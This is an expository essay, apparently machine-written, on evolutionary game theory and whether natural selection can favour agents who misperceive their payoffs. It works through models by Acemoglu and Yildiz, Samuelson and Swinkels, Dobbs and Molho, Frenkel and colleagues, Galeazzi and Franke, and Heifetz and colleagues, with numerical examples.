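# Can natural selection favour agents who misperceive their payoffs?

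## Objective payoffs, subjective utilities and how selection acts on them

Evolutionary game theory studies how the mix of types in a population changes when each type's success depends on what the others do. In its simplest models, an animal inherits an action, plays it, and leaves more or fewer offspring depending on the result. People, and probably many animals, instead inherit tastes and ways of perceiving, which guide their choice of action. Modelling them therefore requires two sets of numbers. An agent's *objective payoff*, or fitness, determines how many copies of its type appear in the next generation. Its *subjective utility*, or perceived payoff, is the valuation it acts on. An agent misperceives its payoffs when the two rank its options differently.

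Economists and biologists have built many models in which agents who misperceive their payoffs survive or even take over the population. This is surprising at first, because such an agent chooses the option that looks best to it even when another would leave it more offspring, and a rival with accurate valuations would choose that other option.

Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, use an analogy to a firm to explain why agents have utilities at all, when they could simply try to have offspring. Natural selection is like the firm's owner, and the individual is like a manager who knows the local conditions. An individual cannot inherit the right response to a berry patch that appeared last week, but it can inherit a liking for a varied diet and find the berries itself. It also has too few offspring to learn reliably from them which choices are best.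 In Robson and Robalino's example, option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, while option B has the reverse odds. An agent that tries each option once, then commits to whichever did better and tosses a coin after a tie, ends up with B a third of the time. An agent born with a liking for A always chooses A and averages 5/3 offspring, while one born with a liking for B averages 4/3. The agent that experiments falls in between.

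So utilities are a proxy for offspring counts. This explains why utilities exist separately from payoffs, but not why the two should differ, since by the same reasoning selection would favour whichever utility tracks payoffs best.

### From the survival argument to evolving preferences

Economists long used selection to argue that subjective utilities agree with objective payoffs. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2002) recount in *What to Maximize If You Must* how Armen Alchian in 1950 and Milton Friedman in 1953 held that more profitable rivals drive out any firm that fails to maximise profit. The survivors therefore behave like profit maximisers, even if none of their managers knows the firm's cost function. This argument is sound when an agent's decision involves no other players. Acemoglu and Yildiz (2001) prove in *Evolution of Perceptions and Play* that in such decisions, if agents reliably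 act on their utilities, only utilities that lead to the fitness-maximising choice withstand selection.

The outcome can differ when there are other players, because they may respond to what an agent wants. Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that a decision rule can be valuable as a commitment, and Robert Frank argued in the late 1980s that emotions can also serve as commitments, because people hesitate to cheat someone they know will take revenge even at a loss. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari turned the idea into a model of evolving preferences in 1992. According to Sandholm (1998), in *Preference Evolution, Two-Speed Dynamics, and Rapid Social Change*, their work on a contest over resources showed that a preference for punishing cheaters can be evolutionarily stable, though the result depends heavily on players sometimes knowing each other's preferences. Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary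 Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, then studied agents who retaliate when it is too late to prevent the damage, and found that mutants with an incentive to do so leave more offspring. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, credit that paper with naming the method the *indirect evolutionary approach*.

Later models give differing results. Alger and Weibull (2019), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, conclude from the literature that selection favours plain material self-interest only when preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed, so that rare mutants almost never meet each other.

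### The loop

Every model of this kind starts from a *base game*, the interaction whose objective payoffs drive selection. In the older, direct approach, agents inherit their actions in this game, whereas in the indirect approach they inherit utilities. A generation in the indirect approach runs as follows.

1. Each agent inherits a subjective utility from its parent.
2. Agents meet, usually in random pairs, and each chooses the action that maximises its own subjective utility given what the other does. Such an agent is *subjectively rational*.
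3. The two actions together fix the objective payoffs. How the agents feel about the outcome no longer counts.
4. Types with higher objective payoffs leave more copies.
5. Now and then a copy carries a different utility from its parent's. This is a mutation.

Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas via Rational Reciprocity*, model the full process from subjective utility to reproduction with one inherited trait, δ, which lies between 0 and 1. An agent values an outcome at (1 − δ) times its own payoff plus δ times the other player's. Agents reproduce with a probability proportional to their objective payoff and pass on δ, except that at a rate ν a newborn gets a new δ drawn at random from the whole range. For example, suppose mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1,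 and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. An agent with δ = 0.5 values being exploited at 2.5 and mutual defection at 1, so it cooperates with a defector, but its objective payoff is 0 and it leaves no offspring from that encounter.

Selection therefore changes behaviour only by acting on the utility that produces it. The same δ also governs the agent's choices in every other game it plays, and a utility that has a disadvantage in one game may have an advantage in another.

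Most models assume that agents in step 2 play a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of actions such that neither agent would prefer, by its own utility, to change its action alone. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2023) gives the example of two people fishing a common lake. A fisher who puts in effort *x* while the other puts in *y* earns (10 − *y*/2)*x* − *x*². If the other chooses 4, an effort of 4 earns 16, while efforts of 3 or 5 earn 15, so both choosing 4 is an equilibrium, and it is the only one. If both fishers are spiteful, and each subtracts half the other's payoff from its own when choosing its effort, the equilibrium effort rises to about 4.44 each. By the original formula, each then earns about 14.8, and how many spiteful fishers there will be depends on this payoff rather than on their spiteful utility.

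This calculation assumes that the fishers have already reached equilibrium when selection acts. Sandholm defends this assumption on the grounds that a player can switch actions quickly, whereas the distribution of preferences shifts only as the population turns over. His model therefore lets behaviour adjust at once to every change in preferences. Possajennikov (2004), in *Two-Speed Evolution of Strategies and Preferences In Symmetric Games*, likewise has agents learn according to their preferences while selection acts on those preferences according to fitness.

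The assumption is convenient because it assigns one pair of objective payoffs to each pair of utilities. But when a match has several equilibria, the utilities no longer determine the payoffs. Alger's definition of a stable preference admits only utilities that give a single equilibrium in every match. Sandholm allows several and finds that slow selection can produce sudden change. Suppose that players gain by choosing the same action as everyone else, and that each has a personal bias towards action A or action B. If A yields higher payoffs, players biased towards A become more common. This makes A more attractive to players who were nearly indifferent, and their switching makes it more attractive still. At some point the old equilibrium disappears, and a large part of the population changes its action at once although preferences have shifted only slightly.

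### What counts as a misperception

A misperception is a subjective utility that ranks actions or gambles differently from the objective payoff in at least one situation. The definition uses rankings because utilities can differ numerically from payoffs without changing any choice. For example, an agent that values every outcome at twice its objective payoff, or at ten units more, makes no error. The amount added must be the same for all options. In Sandholm's two-action model, equal bonuses for A and B cancel, and only the difference between the bonuses affects behaviour.

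A less obvious case is regret, the gap between what an agent earned and what its best reply to the other player would have earned. *Smart Transformations* (Galeazzi and Franke, 2015) notes that, for any probabilities an agent assigns to the other player's actions, minimising expected regret leads to the same choice as maximising expected payoff. The best reply's payoff depends only on what the other player does, so its expected value is the same for all the agent's options and doesn't affect how they compare. If the agent has no probabilities and picks the action with the best worst case, its choice may depend on whether it considers regret or payoff.

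In the public goods game in *Perceptual Rationality* (Salahshour, 2025), an agent contributes if the benefit it perceives from its own contribution exceeds the cost it perceives, so its errors matter only when they change which one looks larger. Suppose five people may each put one unit into a pot, which is then tripled and split equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own unit and loses 0.4. Someone who believes that the benefit is 0.3 and the cost 0.5 has both figures wrong but still keeps the unit, as an accurate agent would. Someone who believes that the benefit is 0.8 and the cost 0.5 ranks the two actions wrongly and contributes.

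A third person might know both figures exactly but get pleasure worth half a unit from giving. This person also contributes and bears the same loss of 0.4. In this game selection acts identically on the mistaken giver and the one who enjoys giving, and most models do not distinguish them. Heifetz and colleagues write any subjective utility as the true payoff plus a "disposition", which can stand for altruism or overconfidence. Acemoglu and Yildiz count both a wrong probability and a utility that departs from fitness as misperceptions, and add that the two can cancel. Suppose a forager thinks that a tree bears fruit one day in four, when it bears fruit every second day, but values fruit at twice its worth. The forager then puts exactly the right value on a visit to the tree. In that decision it is *effectively rational*, meaning that it behaves as an agent with accurate payoffs and the same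 information would. If the fruit were certain, the forager would still value it at twice its worth and would give up too much to get it.

The difference between belief and desire matters once agents learn. The mistaken giver can see what comes back from the pot and stop giving, while the happy giver has no false belief to correct. A model that explains lasting generosity by a false belief must therefore also explain why experience does not correct that belief.

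### Stability, selection dynamics and mutation

Alger also uses the stag hunt, in which two hunters bring down a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch a hare alone. With a stag worth 3 to each hunter, the payoffs to the hunter choosing the row are:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 3 | 0 |
| **Hunt hare** | 1 | 1 |

Suppose everyone hunts stag except a small share ε of mutants, who hunt hare. Stag hunters now earn 3(1 − ε) on average and hare hunters earn 1, so the residents stay ahead as long as mutants make up less than two thirds of the population. Hunting stag is therefore *evolutionarily stable*, meaning that residents do strictly better than any rare mutant. Hunting hare is also stable, because a few stag hunters among hare hunters usually earn nothing. A population can therefore be stable with everyone earning 1, even though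 everyone would earn 3 if they all hunted stag.

In general, call the resident type *r* and the mutant type *m*, and write *w*(*r*, *m*) for the objective payoff of a resident that meets a mutant, and likewise for the other pairings. The resident is evolutionarily stable against the mutant if, for every small enough ε,

(1 − ε)·(*w*(*r*, *r*) − *w*(*m*, *r*)) + ε·(*w*(*r*, *m*) − *w*(*m*, *m*)) > 0.

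Since mutants are rare, how well each type does against residents matters first. How well each does against mutants matters only if the two types do equally well against residents. In the indirect approach, *r* and *m* are utilities, and *w* is the objective payoff at the equilibrium those utilities produce.

*Neutral stability* requires only that no rare mutant does better than the resident, though some may do equally well. The agent that doubles all its valuations, for example, behaves exactly like the resident and so always ties with it. Under the strict definition, therefore, no utility is evolutionarily stable against every other, and modellers either compare only utilities that lead to different behaviour or settle for neutral stability. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton explain in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* that the pull back to the resident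 state is weaker under neutral stability, so a mutant that ties may remain in the population.

These definitions test a population against a small disturbance, while a dynamic describes the population's whole path. Under the *replicator dynamics*, a type's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. If half the population in the stag hunt starts out hunting stag, stag hunters earn 1.5 on average and hare hunters earn 1. If offspring are proportional to payoff, the stag hunters' share rises to 60 per cent in the next generation and to about 73 per cent in the one after. If only 30 per cent start out hunting stag, they earn 0.9 on average, less than hare hunters, and their share shrinks.

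*Payoff-monotonic dynamics* are a wider class, in which types with higher average objective payoffs grow faster, by any margin. If offspring numbers followed the square root of the payoff, the share of stag hunters would still rise, but more slowly, from 50 to 55 per cent in the first generation. Heifetz and colleagues prove their results for a broad class of such processes. They allow types to spread because children inherit their parents' preferences, through genes or upbringing, or because people imitate whoever succeeds. With results this general, a conclusion about misperception does not depend on one particular account of how types spread.

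Mutation supplies the new types, and the stability tests treat it as a single event, after which only selection acts. But if mutation recurs, so that one in every hundred children of stag hunters hunts hares instead in each generation, hare hunters never disappear. Their share settles at about 1.5 per cent, where new mutants arise as fast as selection removes them, a state known as *mutation-selection balance*.

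Recurrent mutation can also make one type more common than another when selection alone leaves them tied. Galeazzi and Franke simulated competition among eight types over thousands of random two-action games. Under the replicator dynamics alone, three types survived: regret minimisers who used probabilities, payoff maximisers who used probabilities, and regret minimisers who looked to the worst case. Their proportions depended on where the population started. With a mutation rate of one in a thousand, almost every start led to the same mix, in which regret minimisers with probabilities made up 38 per cent and payoff maximisers with probabilities 28 per cent. These two types behave identically, but mutation affects their earnings differently. A single mutation can make either type stop using probabilities and look to the worst case instead. Regret minimisers then earn nearly as much as before,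 while payoff maximisers fall behind.

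## Misperceptions that correct another error

An agent that chooses alone where to forage or when to plant has no opponent whose behaviour a distorted utility could influence. Acemoglu and Yildiz prove that, in such decisions, selection removes any utility that leads to worse choices.

In their model the agent meets different situations, or worlds, and each world *w* has a frequency *Q*(*w*) greater than zero. The agent inherits a perception, which assigns a payoff to every action in every world, rightly or wrongly, and it always takes the action with the highest perceived payoff. If *a*(*w*) is the action it takes in world *w*, and *v* gives the objective payoffs, the agent earns on average

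*g* = Σ *Q*(*w*) · *v*(*a*(*w*), *w*),

where the sum runs over all worlds. According to their Proposition 1, a perception is neutrally stable exactly when it leads to the fitness-maximising choice in every world.

An agent with accurate perceptions takes the best action in every world, so no other perception can earn more. A perception that leads to a worse action in even one world lowers *g* by the shortfall in that world times the world's frequency, and an accurate mutant then outgrows it. Suppose that on one day in ten a forager gathers 2 units of food at the river when it could have gathered 5 in the hills. It can't gather more than an accurate rival on the other days, so it falls behind by at least 0.3 units a day on average. A perception that leads to the best action in every world earns the maximum, so no mutant can do better.

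The proof requires that mutation can produce an agent with accurate perceptions, that a child inherits its parent's perception as a whole, and that agents weigh uncertain outcomes by their probabilities. It also requires that agents act on what they perceive, since an agent that misperceives its options and then acts against its perception can do as well as one that perceives them accurately. When one of these assumptions fails, a misperception may survive because it makes up for another error.

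### A liking that corrects a wrong belief

Robson and Robalino argued that a liking for food is built in because an individual has too few offspring to learn from. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, give another reason: the individual misjudges how food affects its chances of having offspring.

In their model, an animal comes across food and either eats it or leaves it. It survives to breed with probability *p* if it eats and *q* if it doesn't. Both probabilities can vary between occasions. The animal receives a signal about each and turns both signals into estimates by the same fixed rule. It values breeding at 1 and the act of eating at *y*, so it eats if *y* plus its estimate of *p* exceeds its estimate of *q*. An animal with *y* = 0 has no taste for food and eats only to improve its chances of breeding.

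Samuelson and Swinkels prove that *y* = 0 is best if the animal reads its signals correctly. If it misreads them, selection favours the value of *y* at which eating and not eating really are equally good, on average, in the cases where the animal is undecided. Only these cases matter, because in other cases a slightly stronger liking would not change what the animal does.

In one of their examples, *p*, the chance of breeding with the food, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The animal knows *p* exactly because it can see how dangerous the food is to reach. The chance of breeding without the food is always 1/3, but the animal has only a hunch about it, which is also equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the truth. With no liking for food, the animal eats whenever *p* exceeds its hunch, and it breeds 50 per cent of the time. It passes up too many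 meals because its hunch averages 1/2, which is higher than 1/3. When it is undecided, *p* averages 1/2, so eating would raise its chance of breeding by 1/6 on average.

If the animal has a liking of 1/3, it is undecided when *p* is exactly 1/3 below its hunch, which can happen only if *p* is between 0 and 2/3. In these cases *p* averages 1/3, the same as the chance of breeding without food, so a stronger liking would no longer help. With a liking of 1/3, the animal breeds 52.5 per cent of the time. An animal that knew the true value of *q* and had no liking would breed 55.6 per cent of the time, so the liking recovers a little under half of the breeding success lost to the bad hunch.

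The liking is still a misperception, and it is an advantage only while the animal's belief about *q* is wrong. If the animal learned the true value of *q* but kept its liking, it would eat at every opportunity, however dangerous, and breed only 50 per cent of the time.

The best liking depends on the cases where the agent is undecided, so it can add to the agent's average error. Suppose that when an agent estimates the benefit of eating at *t*, the true benefit averages 0.1 + 0.5*t*. If *t* is usually around 0.4, the true benefit is usually around 0.3, so the agent usually overrates food. But when the agent expects slight harm, at *t* = −0.1, eating helps by 0.05 on average. Eating helps on average whenever *t* is above −0.2, so the best liking is 0.2, which makes the agent eat more even though it already overrates food on average.

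Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection adjusts tastes instead of improving beliefs because mutation can easily make a taste a little stronger or weaker, whereas built-in knowledge would require many coordinated changes. Even a summary of what we now know about nutrition, they remark, would run to thousands of pages and would probably still guide us less well than our tastes do. A better rule for reading signals would not remove the problem either. In the example, some rules make *y* = 0 best when *q* is 1/3, but the same rule fails for other values of *q*. They admit that a single rule for all signals is unrealistic, and use it to represent beliefs that are crude compared with the variety of situations an animal meets. How strong a liking should be in a real species therefore depends on how crude its beliefs are, which the model does not specify.

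Their main application is to preferences that depend on options a person turns down. People considering a hunt may know quite well how dangerous the trip is. People with a steak in front of them know much less about whether it is safe to skip it, because even many years of plenty can end in famine. A very strong liking for steak would get them to eat it but also send them on reckless hunts. A moderate liking does better if it comes with displeasure at the sight of an uneaten steak, since this displeasure affects only people who already have the steak. The displeasure doesn't reflect any actual loss of fitness. It also gives people a reason to keep cashews in the pantry, because having cashews on the table without eating them is unpleasant.

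### Two biases and two parents

In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, errors persist because selection cannot give the animal accurate beliefs. Waldman's *Systematic Errors and the Theory of Natural Selection* (1994) shows that errors can persist even when accurate alternatives exist, provided that children have two parents. In its example, a person overestimates their own ability and also dislikes effort too much. The overestimate makes them work more and the dislike of effort makes them work less, so they end up working close to the right amount. Correcting only one error would leave them working far too much or too little. Such a combination is a *second-best adaptation*, meaning that changing any single trait lowers fitness, although some other combination would do better.

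*Evolution and Sub-Optimal Behaviour* (Dobbs and Molho, 2002) works out a similar case with altruism in place of overconfidence. A person who puts in effort *e* produces *e* units of wealth and keeps half. The other half goes to other people in forms that do not affect anyone's number of offspring. The person's own reproductive success is 1 + *e*/2 − *e*². Selfish people care only about what they keep, while altruists also value what others receive, at a third of its worth. Hard-working people feel the burden of effort accurately, as *e*², while lazy people feel it as *e*^1.5, which is larger when *e* is below 1. Each person chooses the effort that seems best to them.

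| Tastes | Effort | Reproductive success |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish and hard-working (accurate) | 0.250 | 1.063 |
| Altruistic and lazy | 0.198 | 1.060 |
| Altruistic and hard-working | 0.333 | 1.056 |
| Selfish and lazy | 0.111 | 1.043 |

If each child had one parent and inherited both tastes from it, accurate people would increase by about 0.3 per cent relative to lazy altruists in each generation and eventually replace them. This does not happen with two parents. Suppose 100 accurate people, half of them women, appear in a large population of lazy altruists and everyone mates at random.

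1. Nearly all the newcomers have a lazy altruist as their partner, so they form 100 couples.
2. A child gets each taste from either parent with equal probability. A quarter of the children therefore inherit both accurate tastes, a quarter inherit neither, and half inherit only one.
3. The couples have about 212 children, of whom 53 are accurate. The number of accurate people has fallen from 100 to 53, while the rest of the population has grown by 6 per cent.
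4. The 106 children with one accurate taste work too much or too little. They have fewer children than lazy altruists do, so their share of the population shrinks as well.
5. A selfish, lazy person and an altruistic, hard-working one could have an accurate child together, but while both kinds are rare they almost never meet.

A single improved taste can spread even though only half of a carrier's children inherit it. For example, 100 carriers form 100 couples who have about 212 children, and about 106 of those children carry the taste. Its share of the population therefore holds steady even without an advantage, and any advantage makes it grow. But if two tastes work well only together, a carrier of both passes the pair to just a quarter of their children. An inferior type can therefore resist the best type only if it is a second-best adaptation, as Dobbs and Molho prove.

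Under random mating, accurate people can have almost three times as many offspring as lazy altruists and still fail to spread, as long as lazy altruists have more offspring than either mixed type. When the two types differ in three traits, only an eighth of the children inherit all three from the fitter parent, and the limit rises from three times to seven.

The better type spreads if its members mate mostly with each other, because fewer of their children then inherit a mixture. But Dobbs and Molho's formula implies that more than 99 per cent of the accurate people in the example would have to choose partners of their own kind. In another of their examples, which has three traits, the best type has 43 per cent more offspring than the resident type, yet it cannot spread if more than 38 per cent of its members mate at random.

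These results assume that each taste comes in only two strengths. If a mutation made the altruists slightly less lazy, so that they felt effort as *e*^1.6 instead of *e*^1.5, their effort would rise to 0.232 and their reproductive success to 1.062. This mutation changes only one taste, so having two parents does not hold it back. Further small changes would bring effort to exactly 0.25. The altruists would then have as many offspring as accurate people, though they would still be lazy. Finer variation therefore improves the match between the two errors before it removes either one.

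In *Endowment as a Blessing*, Frenkel, Heller and Teper (2013) study two biases that vary by degrees in this way. One is the *endowment effect*, the tendency to value a thing more once one owns it. In a well-known 1990 experiment, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues gave mugs to half the students in a classroom, and the owners valued the mugs much more highly than the other students did. The other bias is the *winner's curse*, which here means failing to realise that people are more willing to trade away things of poor quality.

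In their barter model, two traders each own a good whose quality only the owner knows, and they swap goods if both agree. Traders cannot see each other's biases, so one trader's bias does not change how the other behaves. Suppose that values are spread evenly from 1 to 2 and that every good is worth 1.2 times as much to the other trader as to its owner. If both traders are accurate, they offer goods that they value at up to 1.5. These goods are worth 1.25 on average to their owners and 1.5 on average to the people who receive them, so a trader whose own good is worth 1.5 is indifferent between trading and keeping it.

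A trader with a full winner's curse expects a good of average quality, worth 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8, so trades away goods worth up to 1.8. The endowment effect that exactly offsets this makes a good worth *x* seem worth 3*x*/(1 + *x*) to its owner. A good worth 1.5 then seems worth 1.8, so a trader with both biases trades away only goods worth up to 1.5, as an accurate trader does. When all partners are accurate, the four kinds of trader do as follows.

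| Trader | Offers goods worth up to | Average gain per meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1.5 | 0.0625 |
| Winner's curse only | 1.8 | 0.04 |
| Endowment effect only | Offers nothing | 0 |
| Both biases | 1.5 | 0.0625 |

A weaker winner's curse goes with a weaker endowment effect in the same way, so there is a range of balanced types. Frenkel and colleagues show that if barter is all that matters, every mixture of balanced types is an equilibrium and every unbalanced type earns less. But people also do other things, such as trade goods whose quality everyone can see. In that case, the winner's curse has no effect and the endowment effect only makes people miss profitable sales. If such activities matter at all, accurate traders earn more than anyone else, and under any payoff-monotonic dynamics only they survive.

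Frenkel and colleagues consider a dynamic in which a fraction *r* of newborns take each bias from a different parent. While accurate traders are rare, the other parent is almost always a biased resident, so these offspring of accurate traders have one bias without the other and do badly at barter. The share of accurate traders is then multiplied by about (1 − *r*) times their payoff relative to the residents'. If *r* is one half, as it is when the two traits lie on different chromosomes, accurate traders must earn twice as much as the residents to spread. The same argument applies to learning if young traders copy how to value their own goods from one successful person and how to judge offers from another. Heller and Mohlin cite this model as an exception to the usual finding that misperceptions must be visible to survive, and attribute the exception to dynamics that are not payoff-monotonic.

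This protection is temporary. A mutant only slightly less biased than the residents has mixed offspring who are only slightly out of balance, and these offspring may gain more elsewhere than they lose at barter. Frenkel and colleagues therefore expect the population to move quickly to some balanced pair of biases and then drift very slowly towards accuracy. In the published version, *The Endowment Effect as Blessing* (Frenkel, Heller and Teper, 2018), they also conclude that the biases last a long time even though accurate traders always earn more.

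The model can explain human psychology only if barter mattered a great deal to our ancestors' survival. Frenkel and colleagues cite anthropological evidence that barter was by far the most common form of exchange in societies without writing. They also discuss experiments in which professional traders show little or no endowment effect for goods they hold only to sell. They reply that making goods solely for sale is a modern practice, whereas early traders also consumed the kinds of goods they traded. A more direct test would be whether people with a stronger winner's curse also have a stronger endowment effect, since the balanced types differ from one another in this way.

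### Regret in place of missing probabilities

All these agents assign probabilities to what may happen, even if the probabilities are wrong. In *Smart Representations*, Galeazzi and Franke extend their work on regret to agents who may have no definite probabilities. Such an agent considers a set of probability distributions and follows the *maxmin* rule. It finds the lowest expected subjective utility that each action has under any distribution in the set, then takes the action for which this lowest value is highest. The agent maximises expected subjective utility if the set contains only one distribution, and considers only each action's worst possible outcome if the set contains every distribution.

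A farmer does not know whether the year will be dry or wet. Barley yields 1 in a dry year and nothing in a wet one, while rice yields nothing in a dry year and 2 in a wet one. If the farmer judges each crop by its worst objective payoff, the crops tie, because either may yield nothing, and the farmer tosses a coin. If the farmer judges each crop by its worst regret, the farmer plants rice, because it risks missing out on only 1, while barley risks missing out on 2.

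With two actions and two possible states, this farmer behaves like someone who considers both states equally likely. Suppose barley yields *a* in a dry year and *b* in a wet one, while rice yields *c* and *d*, and that barley is better in dry years and rice in wet ones. The greatest possible regret is *d* − *b* for barley and *a* − *c* for rice. The farmer therefore plants barley if *a* − *c* > *d* − *b*, or equivalently if *a* + *b* > *c* + *d*. A farmer who considered both years equally likely would compare the same two sums. The regret valuation thus partly makes up for the missing probabilities, whereas with the accurate valuation the farmer can compare only the worst cases.

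Galeazzi and Franke compared the valuations in 100,000 random decision problems, each with two to ten actions and two to ten equally likely states. Agents without probabilities earned 6.32 on average if they considered regret and 6.24 if they considered payoffs. Agents who correctly gave every state the same probability earned 6.66 with either valuation. Agents without probabilities therefore do better if they consider regret instead of their actual payoffs, but they would gain more from having the right probabilities.

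The advantage of minimising regret also depends on the mix of decisions. If nine years in ten are dry, barley yields 0.9 on average and rice yields 0.2. The farmer who minimises regret still plants rice, while the one who tosses a coin averages 0.55. Minimising regret does better across Galeazzi and Franke's problems because all states are equally likely in them.

Galeazzi and Franke find a similar pattern in games. In random symmetric games with two actions, agents without probabilities earned about 6.66 if they considered regret and just under 6.49 if they considered payoffs, whether their opponents considered regret or payoffs. They prove that agents who consider regret always have the advantage in this class of games, as long as the payoffs are independent draws from the same distribution with at least three possible values. If payoffs are drawn from a continuous range, these agents also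 do better when they are only slightly unsure of the probabilities.

In games with up to ten actions, regret minimisers without probabilities lose to agents who use probabilities. Regret can still spread in these games if agents are sometimes forced to do without probabilities. Galeazzi and Franke tried a case in which the situation left both players without probabilities 2 per cent of the time. Regret was then the only evolutionarily stable valuation, because it is equivalent to accuracy the rest of the time. But its lead was tiny, at 6.926 against 6.924.

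### Shared risk and false pictures of the world

Some behaviour looks like misperception only because expected offspring is the wrong measure of success. Suppose members of a cautious type always have 1.45 offspring each, while members of a gambling type have either 1 or 2 with equal probability, an average of 1.5. If each individual's luck is independent, the gambling type multiplies by 1.5 each generation and outgrows the cautious type. But if the outcome depends on the weather, all the gamblers have 2 offspring in a good generation and 1 in a bad one. Their type then doubles over one good and one bad generation, a factor of √2, or about 1.41, per generation. After ten good and ten bad generations, each original gambler has 1,024 descendants, while each original member of the cautious type has nearly 1,700.

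Robson and Robalino explain that when a risk hits all members of a type at once, long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of the number of offspring, or equivalently on the geometric mean. An agent that prefers the sure 1.45 therefore ranks the options correctly, and one that prefers the gamble because of its higher mean makes a mistake. This reasoning predicts that people will dislike shared risks more than equally large individual ones. Robson and Robalino describe experiments in which people do treat the two differently, even when only the others in the laboratory share the outcome. The theory is less settled, because the difference between shared and individual risks disappears in one continuous-time model where birth and death rates do not depend on age, though it generally returns when those rates depend on age.

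The psychologist Donald Hoffman's thesis that "fitness beats truth" is about errors in perceiving the world rather than payoffs. In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Prakash, Stephens, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) compare two ways of using a sensory signal that could come from several states of the world. A "truth" perceiver settles on the most probable state and acts on the payoff in that state. A "fitness-only" perceiver sees only the expected payoff. They prove that, for randomly drawn payoffs and prior probabilities, the fitness-only perceiver does strictly better with probability at least (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of different percepts an organism can have. With 100 percepts this is about 98 per cent. The fitness-only perceiver is right about its payoffs even if its picture of the world is false, so its success does not show that selection favours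 misperceived payoffs.

A main objection to the theorem is that the truth perceiver ignores every state except the most probable one. Suppose a red patch has a 40 per cent chance of holding ripe fruit, worth 10, a 30 per cent chance of holding rotten fruit, worth nothing, and a 30 per cent chance of being empty. A green patch is always worth 6. The truth perceiver goes to the red patch, because its most probable state is worth 10, and earns 4 on average. The fitness-only perceiver goes to the green patch and earns 6. But a perceiver that represented the world truthfully and kept all the probabilities would also choose the green patch, because it would work out that the red one is worth only 4 on average.

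## How an observed misperception changes an opponent's behaviour

The food-lover and the barterer of the previous section gain from a misperception only because they have another fault. In a game, a misperception can also benefit an agent with no other fault, provided its opponent knows about it and responds. Acemoglu and Yildiz give a small example in which one player chooses a row and the other a column. The first number in each cell is the row player's objective payoff.

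| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **l** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **r** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

Suppose first that the row player sees these payoffs correctly. Row r gives the row player one unit more than l in either column, so the row player chooses r. The column player can anticipate this and chooses L, because against r the column player gets 1 from L and nothing from R. Both players then get 1. The row player would be better off if the column player chose R, but promising to play l would not help. If the column player believed this and chose R, the row player would get 3 from r and only 2 from l, so it would break the promise.

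Now suppose that the row player overvalues l by 2. It perceives payoffs of 2 and 4 in that row, so l looks better than r in either column. A column player who knows this expects l and chooses R, which earns it 2 where L would earn nothing. The row player also gets 2. It has made a mistake, since switching to r would have earned it 3 against R. But an accurate row player earns only 1, because the column player expects r and chooses L.

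If row players leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs, the ratio of misperceivers to accurate players doubles every generation. Misperceivers who start as 1 per cent of row players make up 91 per cent after ten generations. Any error greater than 1 gives the same result, because it makes l look better than r.

The advantage depends on the column player recognising the misperception and on the misperceiver acting on what it perceives. An accurate player would earn 3 if the column player mistook it for a misperceiver, and a misperceiver would also earn 3 if it chose r despite its perception.

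### Why a small distortion usually helps

Acemoglu and Yildiz chose these payoffs to make their point, but Heifetz and colleagues prove that such games are common, at least where players choose from a continuous range of actions, such as hours of work. In almost every game of this kind, almost any kind of distortion, in the right amount, raises an agent's objective payoff if its opponent knows about the distortion.

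Let π(*x*, *y*) be the agent's objective payoff when it does *x* and its opponent does *y*. The agent acts on π plus a distortion, whose strength τ may be positive or negative and is zero for an accurate agent. The opponent is accurate, and for each τ the two reach a Nash equilibrium. As τ moves away from zero, the agent's objective payoff changes at the rate

(∂π/∂*x*) · (d*x*/dτ) + (∂π/∂*y*) · (d*y*/dτ).

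The first term is the effect of the agent's own change in behaviour, and it is zero. An accurate agent has already chosen the *x* that maximises its payoff, and a smooth payoff curve is flat at its peak. A small step away from the peak therefore reduces the payoff very little, and halving the step cuts the loss to about a quarter.

The second term is the effect of the opponent's response. The opponent chose *y* to suit itself, so a small change in *y* will normally change the agent's payoff. A little of the distortion therefore helps the agent if the second term is positive, and a little of the opposite distortion helps if it is negative. For example, where slight altruism would lower an agent's payoff, slight spite raises it.

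So a population can't settle on accuracy under payoff-monotonic dynamics. When nearly everyone is accurate, agents with a slight distortion in the right direction earn more and become more common. Güth and Peleg had already found, in *When will payoff maximization survive?*, that accuracy can be stable in a symmetric game only if the second term is zero. Heifetz and colleagues add that the term is almost never zero, though their theorem does not determine where the population goes instead.

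"Almost never" means that the theorem holds for *generic* combinations of game and distortion, that is, all combinations except a negligible set. Adding small random terms to the payoffs and the distortion would produce an exception with probability zero. When each action is a single number, an exception arises only if the distortion leaves the agent's own choice unchanged (as doubling all its valuations does), the opponent does not respond to that choice, or the opponent's response makes no difference to the agent.

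Exceptions that are negligible in this mathematical sense may still be common in life, since people make many decisions alone. Heifetz and Spiegel (2001) also point out in *The Evolution of Biased Perceptions* that traders in a competitive market gain no strategic advantage from a bias, because each has almost no effect on the others. Alchian and Friedman's survival argument therefore still applies to such markets.

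The theorem also applies only to equilibria in the interior of the range of actions. An agent that already works as many hours as it can may have a payoff that would still rise with more hours, so a slight distortion need not change what it does. The theorem does not cover games with a few separate actions, where small distortions often have no effect, as in Acemoglu and Yildiz's game. It also requires that payoffs be smooth and that no other equilibria lie arbitrarily close to the one being studied. Repeated games and games with hidden information often fail to meet the second condition.

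The theorem also assumes that opponents observe the distortion perfectly. Heifetz and colleagues give examples in which distortions can survive when opponents observe them only some of the time.

### A worked example with overconfidence

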